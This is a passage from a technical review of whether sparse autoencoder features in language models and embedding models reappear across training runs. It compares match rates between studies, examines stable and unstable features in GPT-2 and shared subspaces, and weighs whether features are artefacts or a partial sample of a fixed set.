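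The loss also has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the differences between their runs to these optima. If they are right, training doesn't reliably find the best dictionary, but there may still be only one.

### How many features match?

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the outputs of feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They paired the features of two runs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

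Other studies kept the threshold of 0.7 but changed much of the rest of the method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to have the same match. Peng and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, but matched them one-to-one. They used text embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one vector, so their results don't directly concern a language model's hidden layers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and fitted a dictionary of only 15 features to sort the sentences by their role in the argument.

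| Study | Activations | Features in the dictionary | Share matched between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B, layer 16, sentence averages | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
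| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward layer | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, a feedforward layer | 131,072 | 30% |

The high figures at the top come from dictionaries that aren't overcomplete. The Gemini embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, so 512 directions are far too few to cause the uniqueness problem described above. The three Gemini figures are also based on a single extra run per size.

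The figure for 15 features is an average over ten pairs of runs, with individual pairs ranging from 80% to 100%. However, an appendix to the same paper reports that different features within one dictionary had cosines close to 1 in the configurations tried. If that was also true of this dictionary, almost any two features would pass a threshold of 0.7, and a match would be weak evidence that the same feature had reappeared.

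Larger dictionaries tend to match less well across runs, but not always. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features for several models and layers. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell from 51% to 32% in layer 7 but rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4.

### What does a cosine of 0.7 allow?

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with it. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart. The distance between two unit vectors with cosine c is √(2(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an ε of 0.77. An ε of 0.1 would require a cosine of 0.995.

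Suppose two SAEs each have four features in the same plane. The first SAE's features point right, up, left and down, and the second's point along the diagonals. This is the worst possible alignment between two sets of four evenly spaced directions in a plane. Yet each feature has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, so all four count as matched, even if the matching must be one-to-one.

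The threshold also doesn't cover every pair of minimisers, as the ε of near-identifiability does, because a seed study samples only the solutions that training reaches. If a feature reappears in all of 95 further runs, we can be fairly confident that it would reappear in at least 97% of runs trained in the same way. A different optimiser or method of initialisation might still lead to an equally good dictionary without it. Shared initialisation may also partly explain earlier reports of matching features across the layers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned that all of these SAEs started from the same random seed.

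*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses an even looser matching rule. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so a feature can match one that points the opposite way, although the two have opposite effects on the reconstruction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a stricter test, checking whether removing a feature has the same effect on the model's output as removing its match. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A high cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that two features play the same role, especially in earlier layers.

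### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

An interpreter can't tell from an average match rate whether a particular feature would reappear in another run. To measure how often each feature reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 64 features active at a time. For each feature in one run, they recorded the share of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if at most 5%.

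About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. The paper gives the stable share as 52% in one table and 45% in another, for what seems to be the same setting. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

A typical stable feature responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while a typical unstable one responds to words that start with "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. On average, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%.

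Stable features also have a larger effect on the model. The researchers removed random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large to make up for their weaker activity. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. This is reassuring for someone studying the main contents of a layer, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature, which hardly affects these averages.

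A plausible description is not evidence that a feature is stable across runs. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description accurately predicted when the feature would be active, but the feature matched to it in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still received high-scoring descriptions, but retraining the SAE showed that hardly any were stable.

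### A subspace can recur without its directions

When a feature doesn't reappear, the new dictionary may not capture the information, or it may represent the same information with different directions. The four-feature example shows the second case. The first run represents the point (1, 1) with two active features, "right" and "up", while the second run represents it with a single diagonal feature. Both runs reconstruct every point in the plane exactly.

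If this happens, the dictionary is still identifiable, but up to a larger group than the permutations. The stable features can only change their order, while the directions inside a shared subspace can undergo any invertible linear map of that subspace. Claims about the subspace hold in both runs. For example, the part of an activation that lies in the subspace is the same in both, and a linear probe that uses only that part works in both. A claim that a particular feature responds to words starting with "Tor" doesn't carry over from one run to the other. The linear map applies to the directions but not to z, because the same point can activate two features in one run and one in the other.

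Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model to check that this can produce unstable features. It had 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and the other 20 all in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 violate the independence condition of the uniqueness theorem. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly every time. Features for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, but the subspaces these features spanned were more similar between runs than expected by chance.

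The runs only partly recovered the plane. If each run had placed 20 directions at random within the true plane, more than 99% of them would have had a match at a cosine of 0.7, because 20 directions leave few large gaps in a plane. A match rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned directions pointed partly out of the plane.

The 20 directions aren't strictly unidentifiable either, since the data distinguish them at least in part. The researchers selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, added the reconstruction error to that feature's direction, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the features the SAE had learned in ordinary training. But when the researchers put these corrected directions into the SAE and retrained its encoder, the reconstruction didn't improve. The loss seems nearly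 flat between the right and wrong directions, as it was for rotations of the unevenly penalised linear autoencoder.

GPT-2 also shows evidence of a shared subspace, but it is less striking. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run worked about equally well on another run. The main directions of one run's unstable features also captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as they captured their own. Noise with no preferred directions would not produce these results. However, the effective dimension of the unstable group was 59% to 65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for the stable group. A random vector would have more than half of its squared length inside a subspace of 450 dimensions. The independence condition need not fail in a subspace this large as it does in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accordingly say that their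 mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to a related cause, which is having many similar features nearby. Its main experiments use three seeds, so its stability labels are much noisier than labels based on 96 seeds. For example, a feature that reappears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of matching in both other runs and being labeled stable, and a 25% chance of matching in neither and being labeled unstable.

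### Can researchers make dictionaries more stable?

One remedy is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. On four standard tests of SAE quality, it did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the other two.

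Further training made some of the pooled features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help the reconstruction. The method also selects features that are common across runs, so it can't recover a rare feature that each run represents differently. A useful test would be to pool two separate sets of runs and check how well the resulting dictionaries match.

Changing the SAE itself usually costs accuracy:

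| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Features active per token | Stable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 62% | 88.4% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminated unstable features, which may explain why some early studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features matched across runs. Weighting errors in low-variance directions more heavily, which is similar to whitening the activations first, also reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

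Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to examples from the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions from them on text. *Ablating archetypes* (2026), cited in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to the initialisation and the choice of metric. Barez and colleagues describe a more radical approach, which fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE and forces the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they belong to a modified model.

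### Artefacts or a partial sample?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Peng and colleagues argue instead that a large, fixed set of atomic features exists and that each SAE finds part of it, starting with the most common features.

Their main theorem makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m then recovers every atom with

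pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The theorem requires the right number of active features, and atoms that don't always occur together. Unlike the exact theorems about softmax models, it doesn't require perfect training, because it covers any dictionary whose loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible. If two runs both contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.92 to some atom, the two directions must have a cosine of at least 0.7 with each other. So the theorem also predicts that separate runs will share their most common features.

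The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², for instance, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, which is a shrinking share of the dictionary. This agrees with the falling percentages for the Gemini embeddings, although the number of matched features still rose with dictionary size, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856.

Other results from the same study support the idea of a partial sample. About 73% of the directions in the Gemini dictionary of size 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas the principal components of those collections shared at most 15%. It would be hard to explain why so many SAE features persist when the dictionary size or the data changes if they were merely artefacts of the method.

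Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, and their results rule out the simplest version of this idea, in which every feature is equally likely to appear. If each feature of one run had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. In fact, about 35% were missing, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs one added. This could happen if there are many rare atoms, each with a small chance of being found, or if there are subspaces that every run divides up differently.

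Both accounts may be right about different features. The common, stable ones behave like members of a fixed set, while the evidence from GPT-2 suggests that many unstable ones are arbitrary directions within a reproducible subspace. One could test this by looking for a run's unmatched features in much larger dictionaries. If the partial-sample account is right, most of them should eventually appear as single directions, whereas if the other account is right, only their subspace should.

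### Retraining the model beneath

If two models have different activations, the directions in their SAEs can't be compared without first aligning the activations, but checking whether two features are active on the same inputs needs no alignment. Peng and colleagues ran this check on dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on embeddings from Gemini and Nemotron, which belong to different model families. About 11,000 pairs of features, or 8%, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000, or 21%, had a correlation of at least 0.5. Matched features included ones for mechanical bearings and for trade tariffs.

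These percentages reflect differences in both the model and the SAE. Some of the unmatched features would probably also go unmatched between two SAEs trained on Gemini alone. Separating the two effects requires either several SAEs per model as a baseline, or a single SAE applied to both models after alignment, as in McCann's comparison of Pythia runs.

*PhysSAE* (2026) varied both the SAE seed and the network seed in small networks trained to solve equations from physics. Three SAEs trained on the same network matched poorly, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35 after one-to-one pairing. But the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the researchers retrained the network. A researcher could therefore reproduce a result about how localised the effects are without recovering the same individual features.
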